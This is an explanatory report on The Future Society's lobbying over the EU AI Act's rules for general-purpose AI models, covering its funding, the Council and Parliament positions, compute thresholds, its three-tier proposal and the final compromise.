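# The Future Society's advocacy on general-purpose AI rules in the EU AI Act

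## What is The Future Society, and which EU rules did it try to shape?

The Future Society is a non-profit organisation that works on how governments and companies should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2021 it has tried to influence the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, especially its rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT. The rules apply to any company that brings such a model to the EU market, wherever the company is based, so they cover the largest American developers too. In 2024, The Future Society had the equivalent of two full-time people working on EU matters.

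### The organisation and its money

The Future Society began in 2014 as an incubator at the Harvard Kennedy School and later became independent, according to its entry in InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups. Under US law it is a 501(c)(3), a charity that can receive tax-deductible donations. Its *Press Room* page places it in both the United States and Europe, but its September 2024 entry in the EU Transparency Register gives the same Boston address for its head office and its EU office. The register is a public list in which groups that deal with the EU institutions declare their aims, staff and finances.

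It first joined that register on 11 September 2018, two and a half years before the AI Act was proposed, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a copy of the register data. Registration is generally voluntary, so joining indicates an intention to deal with Brussels but little about how much work followed. The organisation's work on the Act itself goes back at least to 2021, when it published *Trust in Excellence & Excellence in Trust*. The paper makes three main arguments and turns them into recommendations for the Act, according to a reading note, *FutureSociety2021TrustInExcellence*.

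At least four people have since led the European work. Nicolas Moës, an economist who came from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, was director for European AI governance while the EU institutions were still drafting the Act, according to the OECD profile *Nicolas Moës*, and later ran the whole organisation. Emily Gillett, a former barrister with 15 years of courtroom experience, held the European post next, according to CERRE's *Emily Gillett*. She then moved to LawAI, whose *Emily Gillett* page lists her as a senior research scholar. The OECD profile *Toni Lorente* lists Lorente, an aerospace engineer by training, as interim director. The fourth is Yohann Ralle, previously deputy national coordinator for AI in the French government. Ralle's remit, according to the profile *Yohann Ralle*, is Europe's "AI sovereignty and safety agenda", which is much broader than the AI Act. The organisation's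 output has also broadened. Only two of the fifteen items that The Future Society's *Research and Insights* page lists between February and November 2026 are mainly about the Act.

The two full-time equivalents of 2024 were really four people: one at 75% of their time, two at 50% and one at 25%. They were the executive director, the director for European AI governance, a senior associate and an analyst. The worldwide accounts are larger, though still modest. ProPublica's *Future Society Inc* reproduces the organisation's US tax filings, from which these figures come:

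| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Share of revenue from contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $469,326 | $511,683 | 33.3% |
| 2020 | $951,298 | $838,001 | 94.1% |
| 2021 | $755,388 | $725,188 | 84.2% |
| 2022 | $2,090,712 | $1,075,832 | 89.4% |
| 2023 | $2,173,381 | $1,193,671 | 96.9% |
| 2024 | $3,406,697 | $1,927,009 | 95.8% |

In 2019, The Future Society still earned two thirds of its income by selling services, but from 2020 on it relied on gifts and grants. Revenue nearly tripled in 2022 while spending rose much more slowly, so by the end of 2024 the organisation held $3.6 million in net assets, close to two years of expenses at the 2024 rate. In 2023, at the height of the dispute over GPAI models, it spent about $1.2 million on all its work worldwide.

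For that same year the organisation declared a budget of €1,990,992 to the EU register (a figure that fits its income, not its spending) and named five major contributors:

- DALHAP Investments Limited, €750,000
- Silicon Valley Community Foundation, €377,000
- Future of Life Institute, €365,000
- Laidir Foundation, €274,000
- Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, €155,000

Together these five supplied about 96% of the declared budget, and DALHAP alone supplied 38%. The Future of Life Institute is itself an advocacy group on AI risk, and it sent the EU's negotiators its own position paper on the Act. In April 2024 it published a page, *The Future Society* (2024), recommending a further $120,000 in general support. Kindora's *FUTURE SOCIETY INC*, a compilation of US tax records, gives a larger American figure for the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $1.8 million over two grants. That figure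 deserves some caution because the grants Kindora lists add up to less than half of the total it states. Sponsors of the Athens Roundtable, The Future Society's annual conference, provide roughly 10 to 12.5% of yearly revenue.

### How an EU law is made, and where an outsider can step in

The AI Act is a regulation, the kind of EU law that applies directly in every member state. Regulations usually pass through the following stages.

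1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. Outside groups can answer its public consultations and talk to the officials who hold the pen.
2. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, each work out a position on the proposal. Members of Parliament table amendments, so a group can offer them ready wording. On the Council's side much of the work happens in national capitals. Pulse-Z, a website that explains EU affairs, notes that interest groups try to influence a government's position before it reaches Brussels, and concentrate on states whose support or opposition could decide a proposal's fate.
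3. Negotiators for Parliament, Council and Commission settle a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. Outsiders have no seat there. They can brief the people who do, and they can publish.
4. Parliament and Council each vote on the agreed text. By now the wording is all but fixed, and a group can do little more than argue for or against the whole. The Future Society argued for it: in The Future Society's *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024), a statement of 30 January 2024, it urged both institutions to approve the Act and warned that a replacement would take at least two more years.
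5. The law then needs guidelines, technical standards and an authority to enforce it.

The last stage matters more for the AI Act than for most laws because legislators left so much of the detail to it. The European AI & Society Fund (2024) commissioned a guide to what civil society could still do after adoption, from the drafting of guidelines to the creation of the new institutions, and how funders could help. National representatives, industry associations and civil society organisations can also contribute to the technical standards.

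### Why a law about uses had no place for models without one

The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, and this design is still the core of the Act (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels. The first covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk uses, including software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit. The third carries limited transparency duties, and the fourth, which covers everything else, has no specific obligations.

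A system's place on this scale depends on its "intended purpose", which *The EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes as roughly the application the developer has in mind. This is easy to identify for a program that grades school exams. The purpose is education, the risk is high, and the company must show that it manages risks, governs its data properly, and provides for human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

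A company might train a large language model and sell access to it. One customer uses it to build an exam grader, another builds a tool that drafts marketing copy, and a third finds a use that nobody had thought of. The model has no intended purpose in the sense the proposal needed. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) likewise argue that a general-purpose system does not fit easily into a risk category because, by definition, it has no specific purpose.

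Legislators had two ways to stretch the 2021 scheme, neither of which would have worked well. They could have left the model alone until a high-risk use appeared, but the duties would then have fallen on the maker of the exam grader, who did not choose the training data and has little control over how the model behaves. The Centre for Future Generations makes this point and adds that a single model can underlie hundreds of specialised systems, too many for enforcement agencies to follow one by one. Legislators could instead have called every such model high-risk because someone might use it for something risky. That would have caught small, harmless models along with the most powerful ones, and made the categories a poor guide to risk.

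Some dangers also have no link to a listed use. A model can help someone write ransomware even if nobody has sold it as a product for schools or banks. Gstrein and colleagues, drawing on work by Maham and Küspert, describe three groups of risk from general-purpose AI: unreliable and opaque output; misuse, such as cyberattacks and large-scale phishing; and wider effects on society as a few rich companies come to dominate the technology.

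The Act as adopted addresses this by keeping the four levels and adding separate duties for the model itself. More capable models face stricter duties, regardless of how buyers use them. Both sets of rules can apply along one supply chain. The firm that trains the model must meet the GPAI duties, and the firm that turns it into an exam grader must meet the high-risk ones.

### The rules for GPAI models as they stand

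The Act defines a GPAI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. To make this workable, the Commission has added a numerical indicator, under which a model counts as GPAI if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations).

The European Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three basic duties for every provider of such a model, meaning the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market. The provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content using the Commission's mandatory template. The Act also requires providers to give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.

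A second, stricter class covers GPAI models with systemic risk. Providers of these models have to do all of the above and in addition:

- notify the Commission that they have such a model;
- evaluate the model, including by testing it the way an attacker would;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it may cause;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering through adequate cybersecurity.

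The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the general indicator. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. Under Articles 51 and 52, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. An annex to the Act lists the criteria it should consider, such as the size of the model, the quality and size of its training data, its results on capability tests, and how many businesses and people in the EU use it. According to the Commission's page, the 10^25 threshold is under review.

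The Act thus has two classes of GPAI model, rather than the three tiers The Future Society proposed in 2023. Providers can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice written by independent experts. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises compliance with these duties, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act.

In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations was pleased that the EU had kept rules for models despite lobbying against them, but saw a large gap in how the stricter duties work. Companies evaluate their own models, check their own security and then report to the AI Office. The Office can demand access for an outside evaluation, impose fines or, in the worst case, take a model off the EU market, but the Act requires no independent check before development or release. The Future Society was more positive in its January 2024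 statement, calling the transparency duties reasonable and the whole approach "nuanced", and noting that the strictest rules then applied to only a handful of companies.

### From proposal to application

Most of the dates below come from Gstrein and colleagues or, for the period after adoption, the European Commission. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since changed part of the Act's timetable. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

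| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, which has an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, the first draft to take full account of the new models |
| Autumn 2023 | In the trilogue, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and other governments challenge Parliament's approach |
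| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal after a 36-hour session, with GPAI among the most disputed points |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 12 July 2024 | The Act appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans start to apply |
| July 2025 | The code of practice for GPAI models comes out |
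| 2 August 2025 | The duties for GPAI providers start to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force and moves the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| 2 August 2026 | Under the Act's original calendar, the Commission gains the power to fine GPAI providers |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, starts to apply |

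## What did it ask of legislators between 2021 and 2024?

Most of The Future Society's known requests to EU legislators appear in three public documents: a blueprint from September 2023, a memo from December 2023 and the statement from January 2024. All three came late in the legislative process, and there is little public record of its requests from the first two years.

### Few documents before autumn 2023

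The Commission took comments on its April 2021 proposal until 6 August and received 304, according to JD Supra. The Future Society made recommendations for the Act in its 2021 paper, *Trust in Excellence & Excellence in Trust*, but any reply it sent to the consultation is hard to find. Any amendments it drafted for members of Parliament or national governments before mid-2023 are also hard to find. Such texts may well exist, since advocacy groups can send them privately. Without them, an outsider cannot tell when The Future Society first asked for rules on GPAI, for testing and benchmarking, for incident reporting or for an EU AI office, whom it asked, or how it worded the requests.

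The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), the web page that introduces its September blueprint, mentions two years of research on general-purpose AI, which would have begun around autumn 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Nicolas Moës, its European director at the time, also represented Belgium on two AI standards committees, one international and one European, and belonged to an OECD working group on AI incidents, according to the profile *Nicolas Moës*. A later biography, SCAI's *Nicolas MOES* (2025), describes him as "active on the EU AI Act drafting" and on building its enforcement mechanisms. That could mean anything from commenting on a draft to supplying a paragraph of the final law.

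### The Council postpones the question

Governments in the Council meanwhile changed their minds several times about general-purpose AI. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) follows the text through successive presidencies, in which member states take six-month turns chairing the Council's work. In 2021 the Slovenian presidency added an Article 52a, which applied the Act to general-purpose AI only when someone sold or used it for a specific application that the Act covered. The French presidency then attached some duties to general-purpose AI that could serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency proposed that such AI should meet all the duties of a high-risk system.

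In its general approach of December 2022, the Council did not apply those duties directly. The Commission would first study the likely effects in detail and then specify in an implementing act how the high-risk rules should apply, as Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) explains. An implementing act is secondary law that the Commission adopts under the member states' supervision. Governments had therefore agreed that providers of general-purpose AI should have duties, but had postponed deciding which ones.

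The Council's definition had a weakness too. Its October 2022 draft, quoted in a Mozilla policy brief (2022), defined a general-purpose system as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech, generating video or answering questions. But a provider controls which intentions it declares, and a model's abilities can surprise the people who trained it. Researchers from the Future of Life Institute and University College London proposed defining these systems instead by what they can do or be adapted to do.

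The general approach also let developers avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms. Mozilla Foundation's *The EU's AI Act and Foundation Models* criticised this as a loophole that a "boilerplate legal disclaimer" would open. Any public comment by The Future Society on the general approach is hard to find. In late 2023, it asked for duties that applied to the models themselves and were binding, and both requests conflicted with the general approach.

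### Article 28b, duty by duty

Parliament took the opposite course in June 2023. It wrote the duties into the law itself, in a new Article 28b, and placed them on providers of "foundation models". Parliament used that term for models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. Providers had to comply before putting a model on the market, whether it came alone or inside a product, as an online service or under an open-source licence.

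The Future Society reprinted the article in its December memo, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). Its core was a list of seven duties:

- (a) Risk management. The provider had to show that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. This work had to start before development and continue throughout it, for example with the help of independent experts. The provider also had to document the risks it could not remove.
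- (b) Data governance. Only datasets under appropriate governance could go into the model. The provider had to examine whether its sources were suitable, look for biases and correct for them.
- (c) Performance and safety. The model had to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability (how far people can understand its workings), corrigibility (how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider had to check this through methods such as model evaluation with independent experts, documented analysis and extensive testing.
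- (d) Energy. The provider had to follow standards for saving energy and resources and cutting waste, once those standards existed. It also had to build the model so that someone could measure and log its consumption.
- (e) Documentation. The provider had to write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that firms building on the model could meet their own duties.
- (f) Quality management. The provider needed an internal system to ensure and document compliance, though it could experiment with how to set one up.
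- (g) Registration. The provider had to enter the model in an EU database.

Providers also had to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. They had to take account of the state of the art, including the latest measurement methods and benchmarking guidance, when meeting all these duties.

Providers of generative models had three further duties. They had to comply with the Act's transparency rule, which requires that people be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system. They had to train the model with adequate safeguards against producing illegal content, without harming freedom of expression. They also had to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

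Article 28b had no size threshold, so the same list of requirements applied to a small university model and to GPT-4. Much of the list was also open-ended. It called for an appropriate level of corrigibility, for example, but no technical standard existed to define that level, as The Future Society acknowledged in December, and a company could not have known in advance how much testing would satisfy an authority. The Future Society still considered the article workable. It called 28b the most "heavy-handed" version under negotiation, but added that AI companies already did some of what it required, such as adjusting their models to filter harmful speech. It also judged the rules on documentation and quality management much less strict than the equivalent rules for high-risk systems.

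Parliament's position also included an AI Office, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. The co-rapporteurs, Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, had proposed an independent body with its own legal personality, funding and staff. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance welcomed that proposal in *The case for an EU AI Agency* because it might help smaller firms. Neither source connects The Future Society with the idea.

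### Agreement on tiers, for two weeks

When The Future Society published its blueprint on 27 September 2023, the Council wanted to settle the duties later, while Parliament wanted a full list for every foundation model. The Future Society asked for three tiers of binding duties that increased with a model's risk, with the full list applying only to the most capable models.

Negotiators moved towards tiered rules as well. After the trilogue of 24 October, Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules, and an agreement on stricter duties for the most powerful models seemed within reach, Kohn and van Neerven report. Spain, which then held the presidency, circulated a draft on 5 November that would require every provider of a foundation model to document the model's capabilities and limits and prove that it respected copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register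 them in the EU's public database, assess their systemic risks and accept audit duties. A company that licensed a general-purpose system to a customer for a risky use would have to name the possible high-risk uses and give the customer the information it needed. Spain also wanted to end the exemptions for open-source models, according to Mangin in *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

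The Council and Parliament still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament thought the question too important to leave to the Commission and wanted the criteria in the Act.

Google objected to the likely criteria for an additional tier. In an October 2023 position paper, it argued that any such tier should depend on what a model can do, as measured by evaluating its output, and not on training compute, number of users or training data (Google, 2023). It wanted voluntary codes or similar forums to work out the evaluations and which models the tier covers. The Future Society agreed that capability should be measured. It proposed training compute as a stand-in, to be updated until better measures became available, because providers know the figure internally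 and can predict it.

Google was right that two models with the same compute can differ a good deal in ability. But a model's output can be tested only once the model exists, and in 2023 there was no agreed set of tests. With a compute figure, a company can know before training starts which rules will apply. Google's version was also a larger concession than it may first appear, because it would have let a voluntary process decide who fell under the strict rules.

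### Why France, Germany and Italy objected

The talks broke down on 9 November at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group. Governments opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the session two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The opposition came mainly from France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies. Meyer (2023) wrote in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that their reversal "threw the whole thing into disarray".

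In a joint paper on 18 November, the three governments wrote that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They argued that an act that sorts AI by the risk of its uses should therefore cover general-purpose systems and their uses, but not the underlying models. As Kohn and van Neerven summarise the view, a separate set of tiers for models would be a "regulation within regulation" and would undermine the Act's risk-based design.

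The second reason was competition with American and Chinese developers, which had far more computing power, money, data and staff. Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France were trying to catch up, and both feared that strict rules would put them at a massive disadvantage. This was more pressing because investors had just begun to back European developers seriously. Aleph Alpha had recently secured a $500 million funding commitment.

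The governments also thought it was too early to legislate. They did not want to introduce "untested norms", as Table.Media (2023) quoted from the paper, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime. Companies would publish technical data sheets on their models, with the intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines. Technical standards could help the rules keep up with later developments. Penalties would come only after systematic breaches of the code and a proper analysis of what had gone wrong, according to a Euractiv report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced.

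In a joint statement of 27 November, DOT Europe and other industry associations also objected that the proposals for GPAI systems and foundation models had "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions". They were right about the definitions, since the Council, Parliament and Commission had each used the terms somewhat differently, and the Commission changed the definitions again that month.

The argument that risk depends on use works well for ordinary products. Whether a language model harms a job applicant depends largely on how an employer uses it. The argument works less well when the fault is in the model itself, because the maker of a recruitment tool or exam grader can do little to correct it. In its December memo, The Future Society reported a worry, common among small firms and academics, that a model without adequate guarantees of predictability could "stifle digital innovation"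 among the companies that build on it. Both sides could therefore appeal to innovation. Mistral and Aleph Alpha spoke as companies that train models, while an association like the European DIGITAL SME Alliance spoke for many firms that would buy access to them.

The Future Society's own count of models weakens the competition argument, at least for 2023. It found six private companies with models above 10^24 FLOP, the level at which it wanted strict rules to start: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of them is European. But Mistral and Aleph Alpha meant to grow, and the strict rules would have applied to them as soon as they trained models of the size their rivals already had.

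### The compromise built on codes of practice

Parliament's negotiators did not want to concede the principle. Co-rapporteur Brando Benifei said on 15 November that leaving the matter to a future AI body and to implementing acts might break the deadlock, but that "delegating is not the desired scenario". By late November the negotiators had not ruled out a code of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

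The Commission had proposed a compromise on 19 November. Its draft dropped the term "foundation model" and distinguished between GPAI models and the GPAI systems that companies build on them. All providers would use "model cards", a kind of standard data sheet, to describe how their models work. Models with systemic risk, which the Commission proposed to identify at first by computing power, would face additional monitoring. Non-binding codes of practice would explain how to comply. Kohn and van Neerven found no mention of sanctions in the draft.

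Nine days later the Spanish presidency sent a fuller text to the member states' ambassadors. In its covering note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the presidency described the obligations as "very limited". All providers of GPAI models would have the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training content that the Act now contains. They would also have to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them, and evaluate their models with standardised, up-to-date protocols. The Act now requires such evaluation only for models in the stricter class.

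Providers of models with systemic risk would also help the Commission prepare the codes, and would have much the same duties as today on risk reduction, serious incidents and cybersecurity. A model would fall into this class if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Its provider would have two weeks to notify the Commission. As in the final Act, the provider could argue for an exception, and the authorities could decide to add other models.

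Much of Article 28b was gone, including the duties on data governance, interpretability, corrigibility and quality management and the reference to independent experts. Energy use remained only in a question to governments about whether they could accept some additions on measuring it in the future codes. Parliament did secure a requirement to report serious incidents and a central authority for GPAI models, the AI Office. The presidency placed the Office inside the Commission rather than making it the separate body that the co-rapporteurs had once proposed.

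The codes were a partial concession to France, Germany and Italy. The three governments had proposed a code in place of legal duties. The presidency's text kept the duties in law and let companies show that they met them by following an approved code. A provider that did not want to follow the code had to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. How useful this arrangement would be depended on the contents of the codes, which nobody had written yet.

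### What The Future Society asked for in December

The Future Society published its memo shortly before the final trilogue. It estimated that complying with even Article 28b would cost a provider no more than 1.34% of its investment in a large model. On that basis, it recommended "more stringent binding requirements" for models of 10^24 FLOP than those then under negotiation. It rejected reliance on self-regulation, light-touch risk mitigation and "unreasonably high thresholds" because it considered them far less constraining than Article 28b.

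The request is slightly ambiguous. The Future Society also described Article 28b as still under negotiation, so it may have wanted stricter rules than 28b or, more probably, than the late November compromise. Its memo gave negotiators a number and an argument and reprinted 28b in an appendix, but it did not draft an alternative article.

The Future Society counted how many existing models different compute thresholds would cover. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered ten models from private companies, while 10^25 would have covered only two, one from OpenAI and one, not yet confirmed, from Inflection. The 10^26 threshold in the presidency's compromise would have covered none, so the stricter duties would have depended on the number of business users or on a decision by the AI Office. The proposals in circulation ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP.

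The deal of 8 December set the threshold at 10^25, a tenth of the presidency's proposal and ten times what The Future Society had asked for. The duties for models with systemic risk, which included adversarial testing and reporting on energy use, were somewhat stronger than in the November text. In a statement the next day, Hacker (2023) called the duties "fairly comprehensive and good" but the threshold too high, since only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. Hacker referred readers to The Future Society's memo for the evidence.

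| Text | Where the duties apply | How the duties are set | Test for a stricter class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems that may serve high-risk uses | Later, by implementing act | None |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Every foundation model | In the Act | None |
| Spanish presidency, 28 November 2023 | Every GPAI model, with more for systemic risk | In the Act, with codes as a way to comply | 10^26 FLOP or 10,000 business users |
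| The Future Society, December 2023 | Models from 10^24 FLOP | In binding rules, not self-regulation | 10^24 FLOP |
| Deal, 8 December 2023 | Every GPAI model, with more for systemic risk | In the Act, with codes as a way to comply | 10^25 FLOP |

### Why it accepted the compromise in January

The deal could still fail. Germany and Italy had opposed stricter rules when negotiators reached it, and France had tried to block the regulation, according to Taylor Wessing (2024). Four member states can be enough to block a decision in the Council, and some governments began to discuss returning to the trilogue, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*. Reopening the text could have improved the rules on GPAI models, but the governments that wanted to reopen it thought those rules were too strict.

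In a statement on 30 January 2024, The Future Society called for approval of the AI Act without further delay. It praised four parts of the rules on general-purpose AI. All providers would have to meet transparency requirements, including summaries of training data and technical documentation. Models with systemic risk would need rigorous testing, evaluation and cybersecurity. The new AI Office could adapt policy as the technology changed. A panel of independent experts would develop methods for evaluating the most capable models and overseeing their risks.

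The Future Society's praise for the Act's transparency was somewhat overstated. It wrote of "publishing summaries of training data and technical documentation", which a reader could take to mean that the public would see both. *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act* counts 31 requirements that the Act places on developers of foundation models, of which 87% are disclosures but only one requires disclosure to the public. Earlier proposals would have required more public disclosure.

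The organisation argued for accepting the deal as it was, calling the Act a "difficult but successful compromise" with support from industry groups, small businesses, civil society and academics. It said that waiting for a replacement would leave people in the EU without bans on manipulative systems and social scoring, and without oversight of high-risk uses. None of these protections depended on where the GPAI threshold was set. Waiting would also prolong uncertainty for businesses. Under the Act, small firms would benefit from official guidance, test environments known as regulatory sandboxes, and fairer dealings with large technology companies.

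The statement does not mention 10^24 FLOP or any other threshold. In December, The Future Society had warned against thresholds so high that they caught almost no one. Eight weeks later, it praised the Act for applying the strict rules to only "a handful of companies", which gave smaller firms legal clarity when they used the models. The two positions are compatible, since its own threshold would have covered just six companies, but the emphasis had clearly changed. The threshold was still under negotiation in December, but by the end of January the choice was between this text and a delay that might have produced a weaker one.

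## How would its three tiers have worked, and what did the final Act keep?

In its September 2023 blueprint, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, The Future Society started from seven challenges that it found mostly in general-purpose and generative AI. The blueprint's public summary names three: generalisation, concentration of power and misuse. In machine learning, generalisation usually means how well a model handles inputs unlike its training data. A general-purpose model will meet many such inputs, including many that nobody tested. The concentration of power is visible in The Future Society's count of roughly 18 companies providing general-purpose AI models, compared with more than 400 providing generative AI systems.

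### Separate rules for models and products

The Future Society also objected that most definitions conflated "generative AI", "foundation model" and "GPAI", so the same rule could apply to OpenAI and to a start-up that had added a chat interface to OpenAI's model. A single definition would either give the start-up duties it could not carry out, because it had no part in training the model, or exempt OpenAI from duties that only OpenAI could carry out. The Future Society wanted to distinguish GPAI models from the generative systems that companies build on them, and gave proportionality as its reason.

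The result was one tier for systems and two for models:

| Tier | Providers in September 2023 | Share of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI systems | More than 400 | The smallest part |
| Type-I GPAI models | About 14 | A larger part |
| Type-II GPAI models ("cutting-edge") | About 10 | All of them |

Six companies had models of both types and are counted in both the 14 and the 10, so the total is 18. The summary gives these proportions but not the requirements, which are in a separate executive summary. The December memo works through what Article 28b would require of the largest models, which gives some idea of what The Future Society had in mind for them. The match may not be exact, because The Future Society used Article 28b there as the strictest text under negotiation and never presented it as its own draft.

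The blueprint also has measures on enforcement, open-source models, combinations of GPAI models and the value chain (the companies from the one that trains a model to the one that sells the finished product). Tiered rules can fail in these areas. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run or alter it, and the company can no longer correct every copy. A firm could link several Type-I models so that together they do the work of a Type-II model while each stays in the lower tier. A start-up at the end of the chain can meet its own duties only if the companies above it share what they know.

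### GPT-4 as a worked example

OpenAI provides both GPT-4, released in March 2023, and ChatGPT, but they belong in different tiers because GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system that runs on it.

The next step is to determine the model's training compute, which outsiders can estimate by multiplying the speed of the computers by the number of seconds they ran. Kutterer describes this rough method in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. A cluster that averages 10^18 operations per second needs about 116 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. The Future Society put GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take the same cluster about 243 days. The Act's threshold is a total number of operations, although Fortune (2023) gave it as operations "per second" in its report on the December deal.

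The September summary gives no figure for where Type-II begins, but GPT-4 would have been in the top tier under any sensible one. OpenAI would have had to meet the full list. If that list resembled the duties in the December memo, the company would have had to:

- evaluate the model with its own staff, beyond the testing it already did;
- have outside experts evaluate it as well;
- write technical documentation, with instructions for firms that build on the model;
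- run a quality management system that records how it complies.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had to meet only the short list of requirements for generative systems. The same would have applied to any other company that built a generative product on GPT-4.

The choice of threshold matters less for GPT-4 than for the eight private-sector models that The Future Society counted between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Its December threshold would have put strict duties on all eight. Under the final Act, models of that size have only the basic duties unless the Commission designates them.

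The Future Society counted about ten providers of Type-II models in September, but only six providers with models above 10^24 FLOP in December. The December count may be lower because it covers only private companies, or because the blueprint's threshold for Type-II models was below 10^24 FLOP.

### From compute to generality, and from generality to risk

The tiers depend on two claims: that models with more general capabilities are riskier, and that training compute is a usable stand-in for generality.

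The Future Society wrote that generality predicts risk "quite well". In December it cited one paper, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, as evidence that more capable models are harder to predict, keep safe and align with their developers' intentions. One paper is weak support for such an important rule, but there is also reason to expect the connection, because a model with more abilities has more ways to do harm and its testers have more to check.

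The connection is weaker for harms that don't require a highly capable model. Kutterer asks what happens to well-known risks in smaller models if the strict class covers only risks specific to the most advanced ones. Bias is an obvious example, since a mediocre model that sorts job applications may do more harm than an excellent one that few people use. Generality can therefore justify extra duties for the top tier, but it cannot replace the Act's rules on particular uses, and The Future Society did not propose replacing them.

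There is better evidence on compute and generality. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a single capability number to each model. Their equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

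One number predicted a model's scores fairly well, explaining on average about 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results. There were exceptions, such as Claude models that did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on one that includes images. Still, the fit gives some support to the idea that generality is a single quantity that a model can have more or less of. Ho and colleagues also found the relationship between compute and capability that the blueprint depends on. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount of capability.

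### What Google objected to

Google (2023) argued against any use of size thresholds in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, an unofficial discussion document known in Brussels as a "non-paper". The document addressed the tiers then being negotiated in the trilogue and did not mention the blueprint.

Those tiers came from the Spanish presidency. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint industry statement, describes transparency duties for all foundation models, more duties for "very capable" ones, and a separate tier for "general purpose systems at scale". Google wanted to drop that last tier because nobody had said what risk it addressed or how a general-purpose system differed from a foundation model that was not very capable. It also warned that one provider could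 fall under two regimes with two regulators. These criticisms of the trilogue's scheme were fair, but they apply less to the blueprint, in which a product is either a model or a system and each model belongs to one tier.

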